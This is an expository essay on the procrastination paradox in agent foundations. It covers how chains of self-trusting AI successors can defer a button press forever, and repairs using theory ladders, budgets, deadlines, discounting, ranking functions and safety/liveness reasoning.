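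Agents that use this chain get past the Löbian obstacle, since each can approve a successor by trusting the successor's theory. They also avoid the worst mistake of an agent whose theory trusts itself, which is smashing the button. If smashing were an option, T(n) would prove that smashing is worth 0 and pressing is worth 1, and because T(n) is consistent, it wouldn't also prove that smashing is at least as good. But the six-line argument for waiting only needs each theory to trust the next one, so it is valid in these consistent theories, and the agents can still put off pressing forever.

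### The Procrastination Theorem

Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong showed that this fault affects every such chain. In Yudkowsky's statement of their Procrastination Theorem, if every theory in an infinite series extends Peano arithmetic and proves the next one sound, then all of the theories have only nonstandard models. A model of a theory is a structure in which all its axioms are true. The standard model of arithmetic consists of the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, and any other model is nonstandard. So none of the theories is true of the ordinary numbers.

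The button gives a short proof. Suppose agent n follows this rule: press exactly when T(n) does not prove that a later agent presses. Let P(n) be the sentence "some agent after agent n presses". The rule refers to proofs of a sentence about the rule itself, but the diagonal lemma makes that legitimate. The following reasoning takes place inside T(n):

1. Agent n + 1 either presses or waits.
2. If it presses, P(n) is true.
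3. If it waits, then by the rule T(n + 1) proves P(n + 1).
4. T(n + 1) is sound, so in that case P(n + 1) is true.
5. Any agent after n + 1 is also after n, so P(n) is true.
6. Either way, P(n) is true.

This proof holds for every n, so every T(n) proves P(n). By the rule, every agent waits. Since no agent ever presses the button, every P(n) is false, so every theory in the chain proves a false statement.

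T(0) wrongly proves that somebody presses, and it can't use the argument that nobody does. That argument is hardly any longer, but it starts from the claim that *every* theory in the chain trusts the next. T(0) can prove this for any particular link by checking ψ(n), but not for all the links at once. If it could, it would prove both that somebody presses and that nobody does.

The proof assumes the language of arithmetic can define the sequence of theories, because the rule refers to T(n) with n as a variable. This restricts the mathematical result but not its application to agents, since an agent that hands over to a successor must be able to work out which theory the successor will use.

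For the Yudkowsky–Herreshoff chain, Peano arithmetic can carry out the six lines for a general n as long as ψ(n) holds. So it proves that if ψ(n) holds, then T(n) proves P(n) and agent n waits. It therefore also proves that an agent can press only if its number encodes a proof of a contradiction in ZFC. But T(0) proves that some agent presses, so it proves the false statement that ZFC is inconsistent, as does every other theory in the chain.

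This would matter well beyond the button problem. Suppose an agent that reasons in T(0) is indifferent to delay, and someone offers to replace a payment it would receive today with a larger one, due when a program that searches through all ZFC proofs in order finds a contradiction. The agent can prove that the program will find one, so it accepts the offer and waits for a payment that never comes if ZFC is consistent.

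### A press after all the ordinary steps

Every consistent theory has a model, so there is a structure in which T(0) is true and somebody presses the button. We can see what it looks like by adding a new constant c to Peano arithmetic, along with the axioms c > 0, c > 1, c > 2 and so on. Any one proof uses only finitely many of the new axioms, and a large enough ordinary number satisfies those, so the enlarged theory is consistent and has a model.

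In this model, c is greater than every ordinary number. So are c − 1, c − 2 and c − 3, because if k is ordinary, then so are k + 1, k + 2 and k + 3, and c is greater than all of them. Counting down from c therefore never reaches an ordinary number. All the theorems of Peano arithmetic still hold in the model, including induction. Induction doesn't rule c out, even though 0 is an ordinary number and adding 1 to an ordinary number gives another one, because induction applies only to properties that the language of arithmetic can express, and "is an ordinary number" isn't one of them.

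In any model of T(0), the press happens at a step like c. It can't happen at an ordinary step k, because T(k) proves P(k) by some finite proof. Peano arithmetic can check that proof, so T(0) proves that agent k waits. T(0) thus proves "some agent presses" and also "agent 1 waits", "agent 2 waits" and so on. This resembles the earlier example of a consistent but unsound theory, except that the bad axioms follow from each theory trusting the next instead of being added by hand.

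No agent in the model makes a mistake. The button is first pressed at some step c, so agents 0, 1,000,000 and c − 1 are all right to expect a later press. For the Yudkowsky–Herreshoff chain, c also satisfies the arithmetical definition of a ZFC proof of a contradiction. It isn't a real proof, which would have an ordinary finite length, but it acts as a deadline. The argument for waiting is therefore correct about a world where time continues past all the ordinary steps and the button is pressed after them. An agent that moves through time one step at a time never reaches step c.

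The false theorem P(n) is more complicated than the usual goal in the button problem, which is a Σ1 sentence. Under the rule used here, agent m presses only if no number encodes a proof of P(m) in T(m). P(n) therefore means that for some m after n, no number encodes such a proof, which makes it a Σ2 sentence. No program can carry out this rule in general, since it would have to search all possible proofs before pressing. So the theorem shows that the theories are unsound, but it leaves open whether they are wrong about simpler sentences. The Yudkowsky–Herreshoff theories are wrong about a simpler sentence, since "ZFC is inconsistent" is Σ1.

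### Does the first theory make the others redundant?

Some people doubted that such a chain could be useful, even apart from its unsoundness. A theory that trusts another proves everything the other proves, so T(0) proves everything that any theory in the chain proves. It might therefore seem that an agent should just use T(0) for everything.

The collapse does occur, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. For any sound theory, adding the axiom that the theory is consistent produces a stronger sound theory. If the existence of a stronger theory were a reason not to use a weaker one, nobody should use Peano arithmetic or any other sound theory.

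The later theories are useful because they let an agent approve a successor. An agent that reasons in T(0) can approve a successor that reasons in T(1), but it can't in the same way approve one that reasons in T(0). The handover loses some proving power, since T(0) proves that T(1) is consistent and T(1) can't prove this about itself. That loss may be acceptable if it makes building a successor possible at all. The stronger reason to reject the Yudkowsky–Herreshoff chain is that its theories prove false statements.

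### How much trust an endless chain allows

Logicians studied such chains long before anyone used them to model agents. *Descending Sequences in Reflection Hierarchies* (Łełyk and Walsh, 2025) describes a computable sequence of consistent extensions of Peano arithmetic, constructed by Albert Visser in 1988, in which each theory proves the full soundness schema for the next. The paper's version of Visser's proof uses almost the same device as Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's, except that it checks every number up to n for a proof of a contradiction, not just n itself. Like Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's theories, Visser's prove false Σ1 sentences.

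If full trust makes the theories unsound, weaker trust might not. Logicians use a scale called n-consistency to measure how much one theory proves about another. A theory is n-consistent if it stays consistent when any true Πn sentence is added to it. Equivalently, all its Σn theorems are true. If it proved a false Σn sentence, adding that sentence's negation, a true Πn sentence, would make it inconsistent.

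The lowest level, 0-consistency, is ordinary consistency. A 1-consistent theory is right whenever it proves something like "at some step the button is pressed", assuming a computation can check each step. A 2-consistent theory is also right whenever it proves something like "from some step onwards, the lamp stays lit".

For ordinary consistency, Łełyk and Walsh give a result by Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay that answered a question from Haim Gaifman. The three showed that there is a computable chain of sound theories in which each proves that the next is consistent. Fallenstein's chain is an example. They also showed that there is no computably listable chain of consistent theories for which Peano arithmetic proves, as a single general statement, that every theory in the chain proves the next consistent.

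The negative half has a short proof. Suppose Peano arithmetic proves the general statement, and let Q be the sentence "some theory in the chain is consistent". We reason in Peano arithmetic plus Q. By Q, some T(n) is consistent. T(n) includes Peano arithmetic and proves that T(n + 1) is consistent, so it also proves Q. Peano arithmetic plus Q is therefore part of a consistent theory, so it is consistent. Peano arithmetic plus Q thus proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent. Peano arithmetic then proves that Q is false, and since its theorems are true, every theory in the chain is inconsistent.

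In an infinite chain of theories that each trust the next, each link can be provable by itself, but a proof that covered all the links would make every theory inconsistent. The condition ψ(n) is one way to avoid this, because Peano arithmetic can verify it for each particular n but can't prove that it holds for all n.

For stronger kinds of trust, the chain is impossible even if each link is proved separately. Fedor Pakhomov and James Walsh proved that there is no computably listable chain of 2-consistent theories in which each theory proves the 2-consistency of the next. The button argument also proves this for theories that extend Peano arithmetic. Line 4 uses the soundness of T(n + 1) only for the Σ2 sentence P(n + 1), so it is enough that T(n) proves that T(n + 1) is 2-consistent. The six lines then show that every T(n) proves a false Σ2 sentence. No 2-consistent theory does this, so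 the chain can't exist.

Łełyk and Walsh prove their generalisations by a different method, which extends the short proof about Q. In that proof, T(n) could prove facts about the whole chain because Peano arithmetic proved the general statement about its links. The generalisations assume only that the general statement is true, not that it is provable. The statement has the form "for every n there is a proof that …", so it is a Π2 sentence. Adding a true Π2 sentence to a 2-consistent theory keeps it consistent, so T(0) can take the general statement as an extra axiom without contradiction. A similar argument then leads to a theory that proves its own consistency.

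Pakhomov and Walsh also showed that the barrier doesn't extend down to 1-consistency, since there is a computably listable chain of 1-consistent theories, each of which proves that the next is 1-consistent. Łełyk and Walsh get such a chain by replacing the condition about contradictions in ZFC with a more demanding one. At position n, the new condition requires the truth of every Σ1 sentence that a certain strong theory has proved by then (roughly, with a proof encoded by a number up to n). If the strong theory is itself 1-consistent, the condition always holds, and each T(n) can prove it using the numbers that make those Σ1 sentences true.

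Such a chain is enough for the button problem if the agents have limited time. Łełyk and Walsh don't discuss agents, so this is an inference from their theorem. Suppose agent n checks only proofs in T(n) up to some length that is easy to calculate from n, and presses if none of them proves that a later agent presses. Whether a given agent presses can then be computed, so "some agent after agent n presses" is a Σ1 sentence. The six-line argument still works, because T(n) proves that every Σ1 sentence provable in T(n + 1) is true. So every T(n) proves that a later agent presses, and since T(n) is 1-consistent, a later agent really does.

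This holds for every n, so infinitely many agents press. Each could in principle have proved that a later agent would press, but the proof was too long to find in time. The same kind of time limit wouldn't help agents that use the Yudkowsky–Herreshoff chain. A short calculation is enough to confirm that each theory in that chain can trust the next, so every agent can find a proof within a modest time limit and wait.

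| What each theory proves about the next | Is there a computably listable chain whose theories have the same property? |
|---|---|
| It is consistent | Yes, and the theories can even be sound |
| It is 1-consistent | Yes |
| It is 2-consistent | No |
| It is sound | No, although Visser's theories are at least consistent |

### Chains that no program can list

After Pakhomov and Walsh found the barrier at 2-consistency, Antonio Montalbán and Volodymyr Shavrukov independently asked whether it also applies to sequences that are harder to define. For example, a sequence might be definable in arithmetic even though a program could list its theories only with an oracle, an imaginary device that correctly determines whether any given program will halt.

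Łełyk and Walsh found that the answer depends on how one writes the sequence down. One can use a formula that defines the axioms of each theory directly, or a formula that defines, for each n, a program that lists the axioms of T(n). For computable sequences the choice makes no difference, because every theory in the chain can prove which theory comes next. For other sequences, a theory may have the right definition of its successor but be unable to prove which theory that definition picks out.

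For 2-consistency, their results are as follows.

| What the formula picks out | Chains that exist | Chains that are impossible |
|---|---|---|
| The axioms of each theory | Some that a Π1 formula defines, and some that a Σ2 formula defines | All that a Σ1 formula defines |
| A program for each theory | Some that a Π2 formula defines | All that a Σ2 formula defines |

The halting oracle can decide any Π1 formula, so it makes an endless chain possible if the formula picks out axioms. If the formula picks out programs, the halting oracle isn't enough, because any sequence of programs computable with it has a Σ2 definition. A stronger oracle, which also decides whether programs that use the first oracle halt, makes a chain possible in this case.

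In these results, each theory proves something about whichever successor the formula picks out. Łełyk and Walsh also consider chains in which each theory proves the 2-consistency of the program that actually comes next, without going through the formula. No such chain has a Σ2 definition either, as long as each theory proves that the formula picks out some successor.

The positive results show that 2-consistent theories can form an endless chain in which each trusts the next. They don't give an agent a way around the Pakhomov–Walsh theorem, because an agent that builds a successor has to write down the successor's theory and can't consult an oracle to find out what that theory should be. The agent's chain would therefore have to be computable, which the theorem rules out.

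The known endless chains are all rather artificial. Walsh (2021), in *On the Hierarchy of Natural Theories*, notes that they rely on self-reference and other logical tricks, such as conditions about contradictions in ZFC. The "natural" theories that mathematicians use in practice, from weak fragments of arithmetic to strong extensions of set theory, seem to line up by strength with no endless descents. If this pattern holds in general, every chain of agents that use only natural theories, each proving the consistency of its successor's theory, must end. But nobody has proved that it holds, or even defined "natural" precisely enough to state it.

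A proof about a stronger kind of trust also covers artificial theories. Walsh (2020), in *Reflection Principles and Ordinal Analysis*, considers theories that describe sets of numbers as well as numbers. A Π¹₁ sentence in such a theory states that every set of numbers has a certain arithmetical property. One example is "Every non-empty set of these stages has a lowest member", which is one way to express that an ordering is well-founded. A theory is Π¹₁-sound if all its theorems of this form are true.

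Walsh shows that there is no infinite sequence of Π¹₁-sound theories, all extending a standard theory called ACA₀, in which each theory proves that the next is Π¹₁-sound. This holds even for sequences that no formula can define. The result lets us assign the theories ranks that drop from each one to the next, and because the ranks are well-founded, they can't drop forever. If an agent's own theory is Π¹₁-sound and it accepts only successors whose theories it can prove Π¹₁-sound, it will therefore reach a last successor, though it may have no way to calculate in advance how many handovers that will take.

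## Deferrals that can be proved to end well

A limit on the number of handovers hinders an agent that wants to keep improving itself, but in the button problem it ensures that the button gets pressed. An agent can safely pass a task on if some quantity goes down with every deferral and can't go down forever, because the agent can no longer defer once that quantity runs out.

### A quantity that runs out

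Programmers have the same problem when they want to show that a loop stops. *Termination Analysis of Linear-Constraint Programs* (Ben-Amram, Genaim and Ouaknine, 2025) describes the best-known method, which is to give every state of the program a rank and show that each step lowers it. The ranks must be of a kind that can't fall forever, such as the natural numbers. The rule that assigns them is called a ranking function.

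One of their examples is a loop with two variables, here called x and y. As long as y is no greater than x and x + y is at least 1, the program replaces y with y − 2x + 1 and leaves x unchanged. If both start at 3, y becomes −2 and then −7, at which point x + y is −4 and the loop stops. For integers, x + y is a ranking function. Each round lowers it by 2x − 1, which is at least 1 because the two conditions imply that x is at least 1. The sum must therefore eventually drop below 1, which stops the loop.

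With fractions, the same loop can run for ever. If x and y both start at ½, the new y is ½ − 1 + 1, which is ½ again, so the state repeats. Ben-Amram and colleagues mention a repeated state as the simplest evidence that a program never halts. The button problem also repeats its state, since waiting puts the agent back in exactly the same situation. No ranking function can give a situation a lower rank than itself, so any repair has to make something different after each wait.

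A falling quantity proves that an agent will stop deferring only if the quantity cannot fall for ever. *Ranking Function Generation with LLMs for Termination* (2026) notes that "less than" is a well-founded ordering on the natural numbers but not on the rational or real numbers. An agent could assign 1 to its first wait, ½ to its second, ¼ to its third and so on, and the numbers would fall for ever. If the number started at 1, could not go below 0 and had to fall by at least 0.01 with each wait, the agent could wait at most 100 times.

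Ranks can also be lists of numbers. *SV-LIB 1.0* (2025), a file format for program verification tasks, lets the programmer attach such a list to a loop. At each round some entry has to fall while the entries to its left stay the same, and the entries to its right may change freely. Suppose a student has three days left to hand in an essay and may ask for two extensions, each as long as the lecturer likes. The rank lists the extensions left and then the days left, so it starts at (2, 3) and goes to (2, 2) and (2, 1). If the student then gets a 30-day extension, it goes to (1, 30). Nobody can tell at the start how many days the essay will take, because the lecturer hasn't yet decided how long the extensions will be, but the student can't put it off for ever. With unlimited extensions, the left-hand entry would never fall and the student could keep putting the essay off.

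This requirement doesn't exclude any deferral that is sure to end. According to *A Primal-Dual Perspective on Program Verification Algorithms (Extended Version)* (2025), a system always stops if and only if it has a ranking function, provided that the ranks may be ordinals. Ordinals extend the natural numbers past infinity, but a sequence of ordinals still can't decrease forever. An agent may be unable to find the ranking function or prove that it works, so some deferrals end well even though the agent could not justify them beforehand.

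A ranking function shows only that the agent eventually stops waiting. For the deferral to end well, the agent must then press the button, which depends on its fallback action, and the button must still work.

### Seven delays and then a press

Fallenstein and Soares describe a sequence of theories that supplies such a quantity. T0 is ZFC, and each later theory adds the soundness schema for the one before it. The theories are consistent if there is a strongly inaccessible cardinal, an infinite number so large that the sets below it form a model of ZFC. Everything ZFC proves is true in that model, so the model satisfies T1's extra axioms. Everything T1 proves is therefore also true in the model, so it satisfies T2's extra axioms, and the same reasoning applies to each later theory.

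Suppose the button agent starts with T7, and each time it waits, it also rewrites itself to replace its theory with the next one down. Its suggester proposes waiting whenever it can prove that waiting is no worse than pressing.

| Step | Theory in use | Grounds for waiting | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | T7 | The next agent presses, or has a proof in T6, and T6's theorems are true | Waits |
| 2 | T6 | The same, with T5 | Waits |
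| 3 | T5 | The same, with T4 | Waits |
| 4 | T4 | The same, with T3 | Waits |
| 5 | T3 | The same, with T2 | Waits |
| 6 | T2 | The same, with T1 | Waits |
| 7 | T1 | The same, with T0 | Waits |
| 8 | T0 | None | Presses |

The agent at step 8 is the ZFC agent from before, which can't prove that waiting is as good as pressing, so it presses by default. This ladder therefore allows at most seven delays. Each agent that waits uses the same six-line argument as before, but this time, as with a deadline, the conclusion is true at every step.

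The sequence could be extended by a few more steps. For instance, ZFC proves that everything Peano arithmetic proves about numbers is true, so the agent at step 8 could hand over to one that uses Peano arithmetic. But the sequence would still have a last step.

A longer hierarchy of theories can leave the number of delays open. Let Tω be the theory that contains all the axioms of T0, T1, T2 and so on. It proves the soundness schema for each of these theories, because the schema for Tn is part of the next theory in the sequence. An agent that starts with Tω can hand over to a successor that uses T7 or T7,000,000. But it must choose a particular number, which then decreases with each handover as before. The index works as an ordinal rank, since ω, the first infinite ordinal, is greater than every natural number, but every ordinal below it is a natural number.

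Fallenstein and Soares don't find the ladder very satisfactory. An agent that starts with T7 can rewrite itself only seven times, and a harmless rewrite, such as installing a faster suggester, uses up a rung just as a delay does. The designer would have to guess how many improvements the agent will ever need.

### A deadline at step 10

With a deadline, the quantity that falls is the number of steps left, and the agent can keep the same theory. Suppose the button stops working after step 10. Nine steps remain after step 1, eight after step 2 and none after step 10, so the agent can wait at most nine times and still succeed.

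An agent that uses ZFC can't justify those nine delays by the deadline alone. At step 10, waiting is worth 0 and pressing is worth 1, so the agent should press. But at step 9 the agent has to prove that its later self *will* press, and the later self would wait if its suggester produced a valid ZFC proof that 0 is at least 1. To rule this out in general, the agent would have to prove that ZFC is consistent, which it can't do in ZFC. It can instead simulate the suggester at step 10 and check its output. At step 8 it would then have to simulate step 9, including the simulation of step 10, so the amount of computation grows as the chain gets longer.

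This is a form of backward induction, which finds the best action at the last step and works back to the present. The post *Vingean Reflection*, written after a MIRI workshop, contrasts it with the workshop's subject, agents that choose an action without having fully planned their later ones.

A small change to the code makes the simulation unnecessary. Let the agent ignore its suggester at step 10 and press the button whatever proof it receives. If pressing and waiting are the only two actions, the agent at step 1 can now reason as follows:

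1. Either some agent presses before step 10, or the agent at step 10 presses.
2. So a press comes even if I wait now.

This proof derives the button press directly from the code, without a soundness schema. It does not depend on why the agents at steps 2 to 9 wait, or on whether their reasons are good. The agent can therefore reason in ZFC throughout and still wait nine times.

The same idea works without a clock. The agent starts with a budget of nine, the verifier accepts "wait" only if the budget is above 0, and each wait reduces the budget by 1. The agent can then prove by ordinary induction that the button will be pressed, because an agent with a budget of 0 presses it, and an agent with any other budget either presses it or hands over to an agent with a smaller budget.

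### The objection from infinity

The agent's argument is an induction with no base case, and programmers have long known that a recursive definition needs one. The argument can go wrong only if the chain of successors never ends. In a finite universe, or with a counter in the code, the chain ends and the agent presses the button. This may suggest that there was never much of a paradox.

The diagnosis is correct, and a designer can use it to fix this particular problem. But no line of the waiting proof is an invalid induction, and a proof checker that accepts the soundness schema will accept the proof. The missing base case is visible only to someone who looks at the whole sequence of agents from outside. A designer who wants the agent to avoid the mistake therefore has to decide which forms of self-trust to leave out, and the objection doesn't settle that.

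An agent can make this mistake even in a finite future, but only if its model of the future has no last step. Suppose the universe ends after a million steps, but the agent reasons as if time went on for ever. It waits at every step, and the universe ends with the button unpressed. Designers have good reasons to give an agent such a model, since they usually won't know how long it will run or how often it will rewrite itself.

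Some people still find it hard to take any problem with an infinite future seriously. The usual reply is that an agent should reason correctly about infinite cases too, as people do with this one, and that we don't know where else the same gap in its reasoning would matter. It is harder to say how much weight one failed test deserves, since an agent that handles every finite problem well and fails only on problems with no last step might be perfectly adequate.

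### Goals that allow unlimited deferral

Counters and ladders limit how often the agent can defer, but some goals need no limit. An agent whose goal is never to destroy the world doesn't have to make sure that somebody eventually acts, so it can leave decisions to successors indefinitely as long as none of them destroys the world.

Fallenstein constructed a chain of theories that suits goals of this kind. It uses the same device as the Yudkowsky–Herreshoff chain but asks for less trust. As before, let ψ(n) be the condition "n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZFC". The theories, here called F(0), F(1), F(2) and so on, are as follows:

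F(n) = Peano arithmetic + "if ψ(n), then F(n + 1) is consistent"

As in the earlier chain, each theory can prove its own condition, so F(n) proves that F(n + 1) is consistent, and all the theories are consistent if ZFC is. They are then also sound. The only axiom F(n) adds to Peano arithmetic says that F(n + 1) is consistent if ψ(n) holds, and this is true because F(n + 1) is consistent.

Consistency may seem too little for an agent to know about its successor's theory, but for Π1 sentences it is enough. Suppose F(n + 1) proves "at no step does the plant explode". An agent that reasons in F(n) can argue as follows:

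1. Suppose the plant does explode, at step 40, say.
2. A computation that follows events up to step 40 shows the explosion, and F(n + 1) can carry out that computation.
3. So F(n + 1) proves that the plant explodes at some step.
4. It also proves that the plant never explodes, so it is inconsistent.
5. But F(n + 1) is consistent, so the plant never explodes.

The argument works for any step and any Π1 sentence. F(n) therefore proves that every Π1 theorem of F(n + 1) is true.

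Suppose the agent's goal is "never destroy the world", and its successor takes an action only after proving in F(n + 1) that the world will survive if it takes that action. If the world is computable and only a limited amount of computation happens before any given time, a computation can check whether the world still exists at time t. The successor therefore proves a Π1 sentence, so the first agent can trust the proof without having seen it. The successor can trust the next agent for the same reason, and so on without end.

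The argument fails at its second line if the goal is "press the button at some step". If nobody ever presses, no finite computation shows this, so F(n + 1) could prove that somebody presses and still be consistent. F(n) would need to prove that F(n + 1) is 1-consistent, meaning that every Σ1 sentence F(n + 1) proves is true, but F(n) cannot prove this. F(n) amounts to Peano arithmetic plus a single Π1 axiom. If it proved F(n + 1) 1-consistent, it would also prove Peano arithmetic 1-consistent, since F(n + 1) contains Peano arithmetic. Adding a true Π1 axiom to a 1-consistent theory leaves it 1-consistent, so F(n) would prove its own 1-consistency, and therefore its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, F(n) would then be inconsistent, which it isn't.

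In the button problem, an agent that uses this chain therefore can't wait merely because it trusts its successor, and it presses by default. It may have other grounds for waiting, such as a counter in its successor's code. F(n) is sound, so if it proves on any grounds that a later agent presses, a later agent does press. The Procrastination Theorem doesn't apply here, because it applies only when each theory proves the next one fully sound.

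Like the Yudkowsky–Herreshoff theories, these theories get weaker along the chain. But Fallenstein points out that their proof-theoretic ordinals, a standard measure of strength, can't keep falling, because no sequence of ordinals can decrease forever. From some point on, all the theories have the same ordinal. Fallenstein conjectures that every theory in the chain has the same ordinal as Peano arithmetic, but hadn't had time to check.

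*Vingean Reflection* calls this solution the consistency waterfall and agrees that it gets past the Löbian obstacle without bringing back the procrastination paradox. It also explains why the participants were still dissatisfied. An agent that uses F(5) can trust a successor that uses F(6), but it can't trust an exact copy of itself in the same way. If it has a strict safety requirement and examines its own code, it can't prove that it will be safe if it carries on unchanged. So every time it examines itself, it has the strange desire to rewrite itself into the next version.

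### Discounted rewards as a Π1 goal

The goal "never destroy the world" doesn't require an agent to accomplish anything. Fallenstein and Soares extend the method to agents that compare total rewards. Each total is the sum of the expected rewards at every future step t, where each reward is between 0 and 1 and is multiplied by a discount factor γ(t). The discount factors have a finite sum. The agent can depart from its fallback only if it proves that the total for its proposed action is at least the total for the fallback.

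A comparison of two infinite sums doesn't look like a Π1 sentence. Fallenstein and Soares rewrite it as a claim about all pairs of numbers T and T′:

(discounted reward of the action up to step T) + (sum of all discount factors after T) ≥ (discounted reward of the fallback up to step T′)

Every reward lies between 0 and 1, so the left side is the most the action could be worth given its rewards up to step T, and the right side is the least the fallback could be worth given its rewards up to step T′. If the action is worse than the fallback, the left side falls below the right for large enough T and T′, and the claim can be refuted by a finite calculation. If the action is at least as good, this never happens. So the rewritten sentence is true exactly when the original comparison is, and it has Π1 form as long as the rewards, the discount factors and their sum are computable rational numbers.

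Take a button that pays 1 at every step from the moment the agent presses it, with a discount factor of 0.9 per step. Pressing now is worth

1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10.

Pressing after one step is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, pressing after two steps is worth 8.1, and never pressing is worth 0. Suppose a faulty suggester claims that never pressing is at least as good as pressing now. The table shows both sides of the rewritten comparison as the calculation covers more steps.

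| Steps covered | Most that never pressing could be worth | Least that pressing now could be worth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 7.29 | 2.71 |
| 6 | 5.31 | 4.69 |
| 7 | 4.78 | 5.22 |

That claim fails after seven steps. The claim that delaying by one step loses no reward takes longer to refute, because that delay is worth 9 in total and the rewards from pressing now pass 9 only after 22 steps. That is still a finite number of steps, so a consistent theory that can do the arithmetic can't prove this claim.

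In the original button problem, no number of steps would be enough. A press is worth 1 whenever it comes, so even after a million steps, waiting could still be worth as much as 1.

The discounted agent can still defer when there is something to gain. Suppose the button is damaged, and pressing it now would yield only 0.5 per step, for a total of 5. A repair takes one step, and a repaired button yields 1 per step. The agent considers making the repair and leaving its successor to press the button. The successor's fallback is to press, which is worth 9 from the first agent's point of view. The successor may do something else only if it proves, in its own theory, that the alternative is at least as good. The first agent trusts that proof because the comparison is a Π1 sentence. The repair is therefore worth at least 9 whatever the successor decides, so the agent carries it out. The successor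 then presses the button, since waiting another step would reduce its total by a tenth.

Discounting therefore acts as an implicit deadline. If an agent could get 5 by pressing now but waits because of a proof in a sound theory, it will press within six steps. A press seven steps later would be worth at most 4.78, so the proof would have led to a false conclusion. This limit depends on the ceiling of 1 on each step's reward, and it would disappear if rewards could grow faster than the discount shrinks them. Fallenstein and Soares say that the rewritten comparison leads to a result similar to their earlier one about safe rewrites, but they omit the full proof for lack of space.

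### Safety and liveness

Computer scientists who verify programs had made much the same distinction between goals decades earlier. A *safety* property holds if something bad never happens, and a *liveness* property holds if something good eventually does. In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) made the distinction exact, treating a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states and a property as a set of such sequences.

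- A property is a safety property if every run that violates it does so at some identifiable point, after which no continuation can put things right.
- A property is a liveness property if every finite beginning of a run has some continuation that satisfies it.

The Π1 goal "the plant never explodes" is therefore a safety property, and the Σ1 goal "somebody presses the button at some step" is a liveness property. In a footnote, Alpern and Schneider quote Cicero's remark "While there's life there's hope." The remark applies to the button agent because, however many steps have passed without a press, somebody could still press the button later.

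A deadline and a discount both repair the goal by making any failure detectable after a finite number of steps. By these definitions, "Somebody presses by step 10" is a safety property, because a run that reaches step 11 without a press has failed for good. "The total discounted reward is at least 5" is also a safety property, because a run that falls short does so by some definite amount, and after enough steps later rewards can no longer make up the difference.

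Alpern and Schneider also note that safety and liveness need different proofs. To prove safety, one shows that some condition holds at the start and that every step preserves it, while proving liveness requires a well-founded argument, such as a ranking function. The button agent's argument has the form of a safety proof. It shows that each step preserves the prospect of a press, but not that a press ever happens, which is the liveness goal.

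Circular reasoning shows the difference most clearly. *Composing Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1993) considers two components that send their outputs to each other. Component A guarantees that it will not send a 1 as long as it has not received a 2. Component B guarantees that it will not send a 2 as long as it has not received a 1. Although each guarantee relies on the other, it follows that A never sends a 1 and B never sends a 2. If either did, there would be a first time that it happened. Neither component would have received a forbidden value before then, so sending one would break the sender's guarantee.

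The same reasoning fails when "eventually" replaces "never". A now guarantees that it eventually sends a 1 if it eventually receives a 2, and B guarantees that it eventually sends a 2 if it eventually receives a 1. If each component waits for the other's message before sending its own, both guarantees hold but neither message is ever sent. The argument for "never" relied on a first moment at which a component breaks its guarantee, and there is no such moment here. Rushby (2001), in *Formal Verification of McMillan's Compositional Assume-Guarantee Rule*, reduces the example to two programs with variables x and y, which both start at 0. One program waits until y is 1 and then sets x to 1, and the other waits until x is 1 and then sets y to 1.

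The button problem extends this example to a line of agents. Each agent guarantees that someone will press the button, provided that the next agent's guarantee is good. All these conditional guarantees hold even though nobody presses the button.

Abadi and Lamport prove that, under some further conditions, this kind of circular reasoning is valid if the components assume only safety properties about each other, even though their guarantees may include liveness. The agent that presses the button at step 10, regardless of what its suggester proposes, fits this pattern. It guarantees a press and assumes only that no earlier agent breaks the button.

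Components sometimes depend on each other for liveness. McMillan (1999), in *Circular Compositional Reasoning about Liveness*, gives the example of a processor with several execution units. An instruction in one unit may have to wait for a result from another, and at other times the second unit waits for the first. To prove that every instruction finishes, one has to assume that its inputs eventually arrive, and proving that requires assuming that other instructions finish.

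McMillan's rule allows circular reasoning as long as it goes back in time. In every circle, at least one proof of a property at time t must assume the other property only up to time t − 1. This works in the processor because the instruction that produces a value always enters the machine before the instruction that uses it. The dependencies lead to earlier and earlier instructions, and they must end because there was a first one. McMillan used the rule to verify a processor design with any number of registers and execution units, which took the computer about three seconds. Rushby later checked the soundness of a two-component version of the rule with a theorem prover. He also points out that the rule is incomplete, meaning that it can't verify some correct systems.

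The button agent relies on *later* selves in a problem where time has no end, whereas the processor relies on earlier instructions, and time has a beginning.

Versions of an agent can each rely on another to check that an action is safe, without any of them doing so, just as they can keep deferring the action itself. *Vingean Reflection* describes an agent that faces a difficult decision and sees a copy of itself choose an action in the same situation. The agent knows that its copies act only on proofs of safety, so it seems that it could take the same action without doing its own check. A commenter on the post objected that a reliable predictor could then tell the agent that it is about to take a certain action. The agent would conclude that the action must be safe, because it only takes safe actions, and so would take it, whatever the action was. The post now stipulates that the copy reached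 its decision without imitating anyone, or at least that the chain of copies has a beginning, so that some version of the agent does the checking.

Alpern and Schneider prove that every property combines a safety property with a liveness property, which suggests how to build an agent that defers sensibly. Suppose that the button agent can also smash the button. "Somebody presses eventually" then requires that nobody smashes the button before the press, which is a safety property, and that the waiting ends, which is a liveness property. For safety, the agent can use Fallenstein's chain and accept a suggestion only if there is a proof that it never leads to a smashed button. Each agent can trust its successor's proofs of such Π1 sentences, however many successors there are. For liveness, the agent can use a budget that every wait reduces. It needs both because the budget doesn't rule out a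 successor that smashes the button, and trust in Π1 sentences doesn't ensure that the waiting ends. With both in place, the agent can prove that a working button gets pressed.

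## Agents that reason with probabilities and expected value

The agents so far have acted on proofs, and Löb's theorem has caused most of their problems. Real decisions mostly rest on probabilities, where the theorem doesn't apply. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits this observation to Stuart Armstrong. An agent that reasons with probabilities can expect its later self to be right without becoming inconsistent, but it can still put off pressing the button forever.

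### An oracle for programs that ask about each other

A probabilistic agent has to estimate whether a later agent will press, and that agent's choice depends on its own estimate of the agents after it. If every agent simulated the next one, no simulation would ever finish. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, get around this with an imaginary device that answers questions of the form "Is the probability that program M outputs 1 greater than p?" M may consult the same device, but it must halt with probability 1 and output 0 or 1. The oracle follows these rules:

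- If the probability is above p, it answers yes.
- If the probability is below p, it answers no.
- If the probability is exactly p, it may give either answer, or choose at random.

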